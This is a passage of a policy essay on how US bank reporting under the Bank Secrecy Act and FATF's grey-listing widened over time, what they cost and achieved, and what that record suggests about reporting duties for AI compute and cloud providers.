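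The official justification, however, rests largely on older purposes. FinCEN's advisory is mainly about employers who evade payroll taxes, people who use stolen Social Security numbers, and brokers who hide wages behind shell companies. In 2025, banks reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity connected with such payroll schemes. Investigating any of these offences would have fitted the Act's purpose in 1970. It is less clear that deporting someone would have, because removal is usually a civil matter and not a criminal, tax or regulatory investigation in the ordinary sense.

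The White House also dropped its most intrusive idea. Early proposals would have required banks to collect proof of citizenship from their customers, according to Semafor's *Trump executive order to stop short of requiring banks to collect citizenship*. Banks objected to the cost and legal risk. They considered it almost impossible to check every existing client, the Miami Herald reported, and trade groups warned that millions of people could lose their accounts.

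The final order instead led to a rule, proposed on 17 November 2026, under which banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other signs of risk justify it. The rule would apply to the beneficial owners of companies, not to everyone with a personal account. It would stop banks from identifying at least those owners by the taxpayer numbers that people without Social Security numbers often use. Banks would also no longer have to ask for the same ownership details each time a company opened another account.

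WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises banks to proceed carefully because a later government or Congress might ask why a bank wanted this information and whether it passed any on to help immigration enforcement. The public can comment on the proposal until 19 January 2027, so the rule may still change. But FinCEN has already asked for reports on the subject without any new power from Congress.

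### The case for one database

Defenders of the wider system can argue that money moves much the same way whatever the crime. A shell company can hide a bribe, a drug dealer's income or a payment for missile parts, and a bank clerk who sees the transfer usually can't tell which. If each crime had its own database, the clerk would have to guess where to send the report, and investigators of the other crimes would never see it.

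FinCEN's advisory, for example, describes how some labour brokers who pay workers off the books also launder money for drug organisations, through networks that deposit small amounts of cash at banks in many cities and collect cheques from the businesses involved. A tax inspector who could see only tax reports might miss the drug money. In 2025 bank reports were linked to 48% of active investigations in the FBI's organised-crime drug programme, 27% of those in public corruption and 15% of those in international terrorism. These figures don't measure how much the reports helped.

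Another defence is that elected politicians chose most of the additions. Congress passed the drug laws and both changes to the Act's stated purpose. Threats also change. Carole House, who has worked on national security and technology, described an "ever-dynamic" landscape at the hearing where Anthony spoke (*Testimony of Carole House*, 2026). A list of crimes written in 1970 would not have included online fraud or a foreign group that uses cryptocurrency.

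This defence is strong for terrorism, a purpose that Congress debated and wrote into the Act. It is weaker for the copies that FinCEN gave to other agencies from 2005, because FinCEN can't show how it weighed the risks. It is also weaker for immigration, where the president and the Treasury acted under existing law.

A shared database also doesn't have to be open to hundreds of agencies. When Congress ordered a separate database of company owners, it required state and local police to get a court's permission before seeking information from it. GAO reports that FinCEN opened that database to only six federal agencies in a pilot. The database has been little used since, partly because FinCEN exempted about 99% of the companies that had been required to register, so nobody knows whether the narrower access would have lasted.

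### Growth without evasion, and the limits that held

The purpose of financial reporting grew largely for reasons other than evasion of the reporting rules. Congress added intelligence work because of the September 11 attacks, and immigration became a subject of reports after a change of president. Evasion mattered more in sanctions, where the Treasury wanted the names of companies' owners because people were hiding behind companies. The 2026 order mentions structuring, but as a sign that might help banks recognise illegal wage payments.

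A high threshold would therefore not be enough to keep the purpose of compute oversight narrow. Records about the largest AI developers would still reveal much less about private individuals than bank reports do, unless they included details of employees or users.

The legal limits on use have a mixed record. The Constitution offers little protection after *Miller*. Any use must be consistent with the Act, but Congress wrote the Act's purpose so broadly that this requirement excludes little. The agreements with agencies set real conditions, but FinCEN enforced them poorly for years.

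Individual officials could also misuse the data. Anthony told Congress that police officers had used resources "like the FinCEN database" to stalk former partners. The headlines of the news stories he cites mention licence-plate readers, vehicle records and unnamed police databases, but not FinCEN's. The stories are therefore stronger evidence that officers misuse police databases in general than that they misuse bank reports.

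The limit on the requests that FinCEN sends to banks seems to have held best. An agency can make a request only about people whom it reasonably suspects, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. In 2025, 1,007 of the 1,065 requests concerned money laundering and only 58 terrorism, but the law has allowed both since Congress created the procedure in the Patriot Act. The requests reach nearly 14,000 financial institutions, but they concerned fewer than 7,000 subjects that year, while agencies ran 63.9 million searches of the reports that FinCEN already held.

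## What the wider reporting has achieved and cost

After ten years of reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, Congress's auditors found that investigators did not use the reports widely and that their value was unknown (GAO, *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations*, 1981). In 1986 Congress made structuring a crime and gave banks more duties.

A compute rule that achieved little might stay small if bank reporting widened because it worked, but it could still grow if bank reporting widened despite weak results. The 1981 findings don't settle which happened, because most banks were still ignoring the rules and Congress could reasonably blame poor enforcement, but much more evidence is available now.

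### What the reports cost

American businesses filed about 27.5 million reports in fiscal year 2024 and 28.7 million in 2025. FinCEN counted 21.5 million currency transaction reports in 2025, about three-quarters of the total, and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Most of the rest concerned foreign bank accounts.

The Cato Institute puts the industry's costs at about $59 billion a year, or more than $2,000 per report. The $59 billion figure comes from a 2023 study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services to banks. That study covered financial-crime compliance in general, so its total probably includes work that other laws require, such as checking sanctions lists.

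GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) reports that direct compliance costs at 11 banks and credit unions ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million in 2018. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest institutions and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven institutions are too few to check the industry's $59 billion total. But reporting made up only 28% of their compliance costs on average, and checking customers' identities another 29%, so dividing the industry's total by the number of reports greatly overstates the cost of filing one.

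### Why 370 investigations is too low a count

The Cato Institute compares the $59 billion with 370 criminal investigations that the tax agency, the IRS, started from reports in 2024. The IRS publishes only the percentage of its investigations that began this way, and Cato calculated the number from it.

For 2025, Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, arrived at a lower figure. But 275 covers only the investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 11.7% of investigations began with a report of any kind, and 89.3% of those with a suspicious activity report. Anthony estimated that the agency opened 2,631 investigations, which gives:

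**2,631 × 0.117 ≈ 308 from any report**

**308 × 0.893 ≈ 275 from a suspicious activity report**

Only about 28 investigations began with a currency transaction report, the kind that businesses file most often.

A bigger problem is that these figures cover only one agency. The FBI linked reports to 5,957 people it arrested in 2025, but did not disclose how many of those cases started from a report. Investigators mainly use reports after opening a case. The IRS searched the database in 94% of its cases in 2025, and 88.6% of the investigations it opened had at least one report about the main suspect. The 88.6% figure is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who runs a busy cash business is likely to have a report on file.

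GAO's 2020 survey of six federal agencies is better evidence. GAO estimated that 72% of staff who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used reports in them. Among those who had started an investigation, 59% had used reports to do so. About 57% of the people surveyed responded.

Suppose an FBI agent is investigating a builder for fraud after a tip from an employee. FBI software searches the database each month and emails her a report that mentions an account she didn't know about. She asks the bank for the records behind the report, and the bank must provide them without a subpoena. The prosecutor later receives the account records but may never learn of the report, because it is confidential. A count of investigations started from reports would miss this case. Without the report, the agent might have needed surveillance or an informant to find the right bank, and then a subpoena.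 An official told GAO that this can take weeks or months.

Anthony replies that if reports mostly help police once they suspect someone, police could get a warrant for the records instead. He recalls a former FinCEN director's story that the FBI valued the database for verifying a suspect's name and address.

His argument is strongest against currency transaction reports. GAO found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed over ten years, although some agencies also searched copies on their own systems. An estimated 96% of agencies used these reports, but 64% said suspicious activity reports would have served them about as efficiently. His argument is weaker against suspicious activity reports. FinCEN said in 2019 that agencies had reviewed at least 60% of them. A warrant for bank records is also of little use to an agent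 who doesn't know which bank to search.

### Has crime become less profitable?

Reports can help investigators without reducing crime. Ronald Pol, of La Trobe Law School in Australia, tried to measure the wider effect in *Anti-money laundering* (2020). He compared the money that authorities take from criminals each year with an estimate of what criminals make, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021):

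**$3 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 0.1%**

Pol put the worldwide cost of compliance at more than $300 billion a year, a hundred times what the authorities recovered.

Nobody knows how much criminals make, so the $3 trillion is a rough guess. Even if they made only $600 billion, the authorities would still take just 0.5% of it. Ledger Insights cites United Nations figures, based on 2009 data, that imply about 0.2%.

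A more serious objection is that seizures are a poor measure of success. They leave out prison sentences and deterred crimes, and they include money that police might have found without a bank's help. In an earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol had called the measure an interim stand-in, and in 2020 he acknowledged that the data were too poor for definitive findings. Counting convictions would not solve the problem because, as IFC Review's *A look at 20 years of anti money laundering* points out, a high number could mean that police are catching many launderers or that there is a lot of laundering.

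The price of laundering might be a better guide, since launderers would probably charge more if controls made the work riskier. The most recent major review, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, *Crime and Justice*, 2025), found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive, though it did find evidence that the system helps police and prosecutors act against criminal enterprises. Levi and Reuter had reached a similar conclusion in *Money Laundering* (2006), writing that the data "weakly suggest" no major effect in suppressing crime.

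Even a fall in laundering in one country would be hard to interpret. Research co-authored by the economist Alessandro Peri, described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026), suggests that rules in one part of the world can push laundering into another.

The lack of evidence for an effect does not prove that there is none, because most agencies did not collect data on how reports affected their cases, as GAO reported in 2022. Nazzari and Reuter also blame the way governments have run the system. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), they criticise the United States for leaving lawyers and property professionals out of the rules, and note that nearly every large American and West European bank has paid fines for violations. These criticisms could support either extending the rules to more businesses or abolishing them.

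Bank reporting widened without good evidence that it reduced crime, but it became useful to investigators, who now have a reason to defend it. Police told GAO in 2020 that higher reporting thresholds would deprive them of information. Officials might likewise want to keep a compute rule, even if it never uncovered a dangerous model, because the records helped them enforce export controls.

### How fines can lead to too many reports

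In 2004 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a bank had wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, mentions the case in explaining why banks might report too many people. Előd Takáts, then an economist at Princeton University, built a model in which a bank monitors payments and a government decides which to investigate. It works as follows:

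1. Monitoring gives the bank a clue about whether a payment is laundering, but the clue may be wrong. The bank can report the payment, but a short report can't convey everything it knows.
2. The government can fine the bank if it fails to report a payment that later proves to be laundering. There is no fine for reporting an innocent customer.
3. If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't bother to monitor payments. A moderate fine makes it worthwhile to monitor them and report the suspicious ones.
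4. If the fine is very high, the bank reports innocent-looking payments too, in case one turns out to be laundering.
5. Once the bank reports everything, a report tells the government nothing about where to look. Prosecutions fall back to the level they would reach if the bank reported nothing, but the bank still bears the costs of monitoring and reporting.

After monitoring a payment, the bank reports it if:

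**chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of reporting**

Suppose a report costs the bank $100 and the government discovers one in ten laundering payments that the bank doesn't report. If a suspicious payment has a 1 in 20 chance of being laundering, the bank will report it when the fine exceeds $20,000. If an innocent-looking payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the bank will report that too when the fine exceeds $1 million. A fine between these amounts gives the government useful reports, if it is also high enough to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank.

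In Takáts's model, the government should reduce the fine if laundering becomes more harmful, because it will then investigate more. In the example, doubling the chance of discovery would lower the upper limit on the fine from $1 million to $500,000. Making reports cheaper also encourages over-reporting, so Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each one. He also suggests exempting banks with good reporting records from fines for a time.

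American data from the period fit the model but are not strong evidence for it. Reports from banks rose steeply between 1996 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected anything. However, FinCEN first imposed fines for failing to report in 2002, after prosecutions had begun to fall. Takáts notes that other penalties had been rising since 1996, but prosecutors may also have had different priorities after the September 11 attacks.

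Reporting can widen without a new legal duty. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look*, banks filed 927,000 suspicious activity reports in 2014, about 55% more than if the trend from before the Patriot Act had continued. The Act had not expanded what banks had to report. Possible explanations include banks' fear of penalties, concern for their reputations, and natural growth in suspicious transactions.

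Evidence from Italy suggests that moderate pressure can help. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This counts against the idea that any extra pressure produces useless reports, but it is compatible with the model, in which fines do harm only above a certain level.

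The model also fits the search for new suspects better than the investigation of known ones. Too many reports make new suspects harder to find, because the suspicious reports no longer stand out, but they are much less of a problem for an investigator who already has a name to search for in the database. That may help explain why reports start few IRS investigations but appear in most of them. It also means that over-reporting causes less trouble for officials than for the innocent people whose records they keep.

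### What the model predicts for cloud providers

Egan and Heim's scheme would include both reports on high-risk customers and serious penalties. If a cloud provider risked a large fine for failing to report one such customer but nothing for reporting a harmless one, the model predicts that the provider would report too many customers.

Cloud providers might be even more likely than banks to do this. They usually can't inspect a customer's code or data, so their clues would be weak, and the model's upper limit on useful fines falls as clues get less reliable. Software could also make reports very easy to file. A government that feared a catastrophe would investigate thoroughly, which lowers the limit further.

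The prediction applies only to reports that depend on judgement. A regulator can check afterwards whether a customer used 10^25 FLOP, so a provider has no reason to report someone who clearly used less. The number of customers covered also matters. If a rule covered only 30 large developers, providers could report all of them and officials could still read every report. A duty to report any suspicious customer, however small, could produce far more reports than officials could read, and many would concern individuals.

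Regulators could reduce the risk by defining the high-risk profile narrowly and keeping fines for honest mistakes moderate. Takáts's reporting fee might also work for cloud providers, but it could discourage a small provider from making a useful report.

### Customers whom banks report or turn away

Most currency transaction reports concern lawful business. Among those that identify an industry, the most common customers are food shops, restaurants and petrol stations. GAO found that investigators opened reports on these businesses less often than average. Until June 2024, FinCEN's policy was to keep currency transaction reports available to investigators indefinitely.

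Banks also collect details that many investigators rarely use. The form for these reports has 57 fields, some of them optional. Between 2019 and 2023, banks and other businesses filled in the customer's gender on 77% of forms, although GAO estimated that about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never used that information. Examiners expect a bank to include optional details that it already knows. Bank representatives said some customers were reluctant to answer such questions.

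A bank can avoid both the paperwork and the risk of a fine by refusing a customer, an option Takáts's model leaves out. For example, if a small money-transfer shop brings its bank $2,000 a year in fees but monitoring the account costs $3,000, the bank loses money even if the shop is entirely honest. The bank may close the account or stop serving money-transfer businesses altogether, which bankers call de-risking. Some of the banks in GAO's 2020 study had limited higher-risk activities to control their costs.

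The effects can extend to whole countries. Nazzari and Reuter describe how financial institutions commonly cut ties with certain poor countries to reduce their risk. South Sudan has been unable to meet international standards, and as a result it has had trouble obtaining finance and has received less development aid. People there can lose access to banking without having done anything suspicious.

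Account closures are hard to challenge because suspicious activity reports are secret, and someone who loses an account may never learn whether a report played a part. The Cato Institute counts such closures among the costs of the Bank Secrecy Act, although banks also close accounts for other reasons.

Cloud providers would have similar reasons to turn customers away. A start-up with foreign directors and unusual funding might match several of the warning signs that Egan and Heim suggest. A provider could spend time investigating it, or rent the same scarce chips to a better-known company. This could happen even under a rule with a very high threshold. The start-up would also have fewer alternatives than someone who loses a bank account, because only a few cloud companies can rent out chips by the thousand.

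## How the Financial Action Task Force pushes countries towards stricter rules

The standards that South Sudan has struggled to meet come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body based in Paris. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other governments, at first to deal with drug profits. FATF is not based on a treaty, and it can't fine a country or order a parliament to pass a law. Even so, nearly every government has promised to follow its standards, and many have rewritten their laws to do so.

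In the United States, Congress and the Treasury chose to widen bank reporting. Governments elsewhere have often widened it because they feared how foreign banks and investors would react if FATF criticised them. An international body for compute could put similar pressure on countries whose voters and officials never asked for oversight of computers.

### Ratings and lists

In 1990 FATF issued 40 recommendations on which acts countries should make crimes, what checks banks should make on customers, and what reports banks should file. Members at first relied on persuasion and rejected a blacklist. They changed their minds in 2000, and blacklisted 23 countries and territories in that year and the next.

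Experts from other countries evaluate each government roughly once every ten years. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) describe the process in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank. A team of about five specialists in law, finance and policing studies the country's rules and then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members meet to discuss the team's report. The country can dispute its ratings before the meeting, but the members decide the final wording.

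The report contains two sets of ratings. The first, for technical compliance, covers whether the necessary laws and institutions exist. For each recommendation, the team rates the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, as the website FinIntegrity explains. The second, for effectiveness, covers whether the system works in practice, for example whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The team rates effectiveness from high to low on each of 11 outcomes.

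According to FATF, an evaluation leads to a closer review if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The country is non-compliant or only partially compliant on 20 or more recommendations.
- It has one of those two ratings on at least three of six core recommendations. These cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious activity reports.
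- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on nine or more outcomes, and low on at least two of them.
- Its effectiveness is low on six or more outcomes.

A country can therefore pass every law that FATF recommends and still fail because its officials use them too little. The current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on effectiveness than earlier rounds did.

A country that fails has a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, FATF puts it on the grey list, its public list of countries under increased monitoring, and agrees an action plan with the government. Once the country completes the plan, reviewers visit to check that the reforms are likely to last, as Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority explains in *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025). FATF then removes the country from the list.

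FATF can put countries that don't cooperate on a separate blacklist. In October 2026 the blacklist contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to have banks make extra checks on business with Myanmar.

By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories, publicly named 112 of them, and later removed 85 of those from its lists after they made reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. The grey list had 22 entries in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). FATF removed four of these, including Bulgaria and Monaco, in October. Vietnam stayed on the list, and Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for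 Reuters, in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, that FATF had put it on notice for slow reform.

### South Africa's four years of reform

In June 2021 FATF's members adopted an evaluation of South Africa that recommended 67 actions. The government had to improve quickly to stay off the list. In 2022 Parliament passed the General Laws (Anti-Money Laundering and Combating Terrorism Financing) Amendment Act, which changed several statutes. It required companies and trusts to record who really owned or controlled them, and it required charities that worked or sent money abroad to register with the state. An earlier draft would have made every charity register, but the government narrowed it after charities objected.

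FATF put South Africa on the grey list in February 2023 anyway, with a 22-item action plan. By early 2025 the country had completed 20 of the items, according to *South Africa removed from FATF increased monitoring list* (2025), a notice from STEP, a professional body for inheritance and trust advisers. FATF removed South Africa on 24 October 2025, after 32 months on the list according to its Treasury's *South Africa exiting FATF greylist on 24 October 2025* (2025).

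The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) lists wider regulation of businesses and stricter reporting duties among South Africa's reforms. But much of the action plan concerned how officials used their powers. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) records that the country had to show a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of serious money laundering, and that its police had to request information from the financial intelligence centre more often. South Africa had to convince foreign reviewers that its agencies were making more use of such information, whereas American agencies decide for themselves how often to search bank reports.

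Kenya's action plan also requires it to get banks and other businesses to file more suspicious transaction reports. If Kenya does this by threatening heavy fines, Takáts's model predicts that banks will report harmless customers too. FATF sometimes asks for better reports, as it did with the British Virgin Islands, but a reviewer can count reports more easily than judge their quality.

South Africa's next evaluation was due in 2026–27, only a year or two after it left the list. A government that reversed its reforms after leaving the list would risk being put back on it.

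### How much a listing costs

The grey list puts pressure on countries mostly through what banks and investors do on their own. It carries no formal penalty. FATF doesn't ask banks to make extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and says it doesn't want banks to cut off whole classes of customers.

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement" in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019). Suppose a bank in New York handles dollar payments for a small bank in a country that FATF has just listed. FinCEN tells American banks to take the lists into account when they review their policies. If the extra checks would cost more than the small bank brings in, the New York bank may end the relationship. The country's government then has a reason to pass the laws FATF wants, although no foreign government has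 threatened it.

Morse compared 39 countries between 2010 and 2015, including ten that FATF had grey-listed. Grey-listing was associated with a fall of about 15% in what a country's banks owed to foreigners, a measure of money coming into the country. Morse also found that the lists significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing.

A larger study for the International Monetary Fund, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), reached a similar conclusion about money. It used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. The researchers used lasso, a machine-learning technique, to choose which other influences on investment to control for, from a range that included American interest rates and domestic growth. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of quarterly GDP.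 For a country that produces $100 billion a year, that would be $1.9 billion less in a quarter.

Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and estimated a smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. They also compared flows just before and after FATF published its decisions. This helps to separate the effect of the list from that of the bad evaluation, which banks could already have read. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when a country was listed. Only 40 to 70% of the loss was recovered after delisting, probably because banks that had ended relationships faced the cost of rebuilding them.

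The largest estimates are open to doubt. Missing data left Morse's main analysis with only 656 quarterly observations. The same comparison using 2,680 observations from 47 listed countries and 88 others gives a fall of less than 3%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Similar tests on foreign direct investment, incoming portfolio investment and World Bank aid show no reliable fall either. One explanation is that banks already consult dozens of official lists and buy risk profiles of individual customers from private firms, so a list of countries adds little to what they know.

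As Kida and Paetzold report, an earlier study of messages on SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments, found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments from abroad. It found no consistent change in the payments they sent. Grey-listing therefore probably reduces the money flowing into a country, but by much less than 7.6% of GDP.

The lists can lead countries to change their laws even if being listed does little harm. Finance ministers have to decide on reforms before they know how much harm a listing would do, and officials in many countries have said they acted out of fear of the lists. A body overseeing AI computing power might likewise need only a penalty that governments believed would be harmful.

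### From drug money to cryptocurrency

FATF's standards have expanded in much the same order as American law. They covered drug money in 1990 and the proceeds of other serious crimes from 1996. In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, members added special recommendations on terrorist financing. *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financial Enforcement Regimes* (Zagaris, 2004) traces how governments and international bodies came to use their money-laundering controls against terrorist financing as well.

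In 2003 FATF extended the duties to lawyers, accountants, estate agents and dealers in precious metals. In 2012 it added measures against people who finance the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2019 it brought in detailed rules for businesses that exchange or hold virtual assets such as Bitcoin. These businesses have to identify occasional customers once a transaction exceeds $1,000, compared with the usual threshold of $15,000.

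These changes widened the rules in three of the same ways as bank reporting in America, to cover more businesses, new purposes and, for virtual assets, smaller amounts. Evasion explains some of the changes, because a criminal who avoids banks may use a lawyer's client account or a crypto exchange instead. But evasion doesn't explain the addition of terrorism or weapons, which were new targets for existing controls.

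Because the recommendations aren't a treaty, members can change them at a meeting, without waiting for parliaments to ratify the changes. Evaluators then rate countries against the new version. By October 2025, Bolivia's action plan included inspecting lawyers and estate agents, and Vietnam's included regulating virtual assets. Each country still has to pass its own laws, but its parliament knows that refusing could put the country on the list or keep it there.

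### The United States can depart from the standards

FATF has not put the United States on its grey list, although the country has fallen well short of some of these standards. In its 2016 evaluation, FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating on company ownership and on the duties of lawyers and estate agents. The United States has since created a register of company owners, but then exempted nearly all the companies that were supposed to report to it.

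FATF's criteria partly explain why some countries with gaps in their rules stay off the grey list, since a country with active prosecutors and good laws in most areas can be non-compliant on several recommendations without triggering a review. But no G7 country has ever been on the list, and critics see a pattern. The law blog Afronomicslaw points out that FATF has not listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan either, although all four rank among the world's main suppliers of financial secrecy.

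Threatening to list the United States would also make little sense. Market enforcement works largely because other countries need access to dollars and American banks. American banks can't very well cut off their own country, and foreign banks could hardly stop dealing with it.

### Charities and poor countries

In its rules on terrorist financing, FATF tells governments to watch for charities that terrorists might exploit. Some governments have used this as a reason to control charities in general. In October 2025 FATF said it was "especially concerned" about Venezuela's oversight of non-profit organisations, and urged the government to reconsider parts of a law it had passed in November 2024. In response to this kind of abuse, FATF says monitoring should focus on charities at real risk and leave legitimate work alone, and many action plans now include this condition. But FATF's main tool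 against Venezuela is the grey list, and Venezuela was already on it.

Poor countries are the most likely to lack the staff and money that reform requires. More than a third of the world's least developed countries have appeared on the grey list, according to an article in IFC Review that defends FATF's approach. U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre, warns that listing can reduce foreign aid as well as banking services, and that this hurts lower-income countries most. In sub-Saharan Africa, more than half the population has no bank account. *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, argues that listing makes it even harder for people there to get basic financial services.

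FATF has made some concessions. FATF (2024) announced that reviews would concentrate on its own members, richer countries and others that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system, so that fewer of the poorest countries would be listed. In February 2025 it revised its standards to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. A bank might, for example, let someone without a passport open an account with a low limit. FATF followed this in June with guidance on financial inclusion.

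These changes allow regulators to be lenient, but banks still decide whom to serve. Unless regulators also reduce the risk of fines, many banks will probably keep turning away customers who bring in little money.

### What a compute version would need

A similar system for compute would need a standard that countries could adopt, a body to evaluate them against it, and a penalty that governments feared. Compute has no international standard, evaluator or penalty like FATF's.

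| | Bank reporting | Compute at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | FATF's 40 recommendations | No international standard; the EU has its own threshold of 10^25 FLOP |
| Evaluator | Experts from other governments | None |
| Penalty | Public lists, and the reaction of banks and investors | National export controls on chips, mainly American |

Researchers have proposed ways to fill the gaps. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) borrow partly from controls on money laundering. They divide the work into setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. Their system would include an international register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and hardware that stops a training run at a set number of FLOP. They don't assume that governments are ready to agree. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further. The autumn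 2026 talks on AI between the United States and China had not led to a published compute standard by early December.

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures that often appear in such proposals: 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. The second equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed. At half utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the first figure in about 56 hours:

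**10^25 ÷ (0.5 × 10^20) = 200,000 seconds**

Either limit would be far above anything an individual could own. A body that used either one could also be much smaller than FATF. Money can pass through a bank in any country, so FATF tries to evaluate every country. Clusters of 100,000 chips are expensive, and evaluators would need to visit only the countries that had them or were building them. With a limit of 16 chips, evaluators would need to visit almost every country that had a university or a cloud provider.

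The penalty is the part of an AI equivalent to FATF that is closest to existing. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that the United States had great influence over the supply of advanced chips and was home to most large cloud providers. They cited a suggestion by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the United States sell the best chips only to buyers who accept minimum safety standards. This would be a more direct threat than the grey list, because FATF depends on thousands of banks to react to its lists, whereas the American government could stop chip sales by ordering a few companies to do so.

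But the threat would weaken as other countries learned to make good chips. Egan and Heim also warned that if the United States cut China off from its cloud providers completely, China might concentrate on building its own capacity or find access elsewhere. They therefore wanted other countries to adopt consistent standards, so that a customer refused by an American provider couldn't rent from a laxer one. FATF put pressure on tax havens for the same reason, and Nussbaum expects similar evasion from AI companies.

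A penalty that relied on withholding American chips would put even less pressure on the United States than the grey list does. That would matter more for AI than for money laundering, because American companies train many of the most advanced models. A body overseeing compute could enforce strict rules in countries with few large clusters while the leading developers answered only to their own government.

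Whether the rules applied to smaller users would depend partly on who could change the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise it regularly, and suggest adjusting it when developers reach a given level of performance with less computation. This would usually mean lowering it. If member countries had agreed to follow the panel, smaller developers in all of them could come under the rules without a new vote in any parliament. The panel could also relax the rules. FATF has done so for poor countries, but only after 35 years and after more than a third of the least developed countries had been on its list.

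## Which reporting duties have been cut back and which have not

American officials have abandoned several financial reporting duties, including one that covered about 32 million companies. Most of these duties were new or had not yet taken effect, and older duties, which cover far more private individuals, are still in force. This record matters for AI oversight because if bank reporting works like a ratchet, widening repeatedly and rarely or never narrowing, a government that adopts even a modest compute threshold may never be able to go back.

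### The register of company owners

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to help police trace the people behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who owns money or property. Banks already asked corporate customers who their beneficial owners were, but the government had no central list. The Act required companies to report their owners to FinCEN but exempted many large companies, so most of those affected were small. A plumber who had set up a company for her business would have had to send FinCEN her name, home address, date of birth and a copy of an identity document.

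Opponents went to court before the duty began. Hussein (2022), in *Small business lobby sues over money laundering transparency initiative*, reported that a small-business group had accused the government of "gross government overreach". Companies had to start reporting on 1 January 2024, but judges issued nationwide injunctions against the rule late that year and early in 2025. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury said it would stop enforcing the Act against American citizens and companies, and on 26 March FinCEN exempted them. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, put the number of companies that still had to report at about 20,000, all of them foreign:

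**20,000 ÷ 32,000,000 ≈ 0.06%**

FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a final rule on 11 August 2026. The Act lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used this power to exempt every company formed in the United States. In the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), he described the duty as a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners". Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

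According to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, FinCEN also promised to delete the information Americans had already reported, as some commenters on the interim rule had urged. It plans to go through the database once and remove records it can link to an American, for example through a US passport or driver's licence. It will not delete information that arrives after 10 February 2027.

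Deleting the records would go further than ending the reporting duty. Stored records make a later extension easier, as the simple street cameras do in Volokh's example. If FinCEN deletes its records, a future government that wanted the register back would have to collect the information again from millions of companies.

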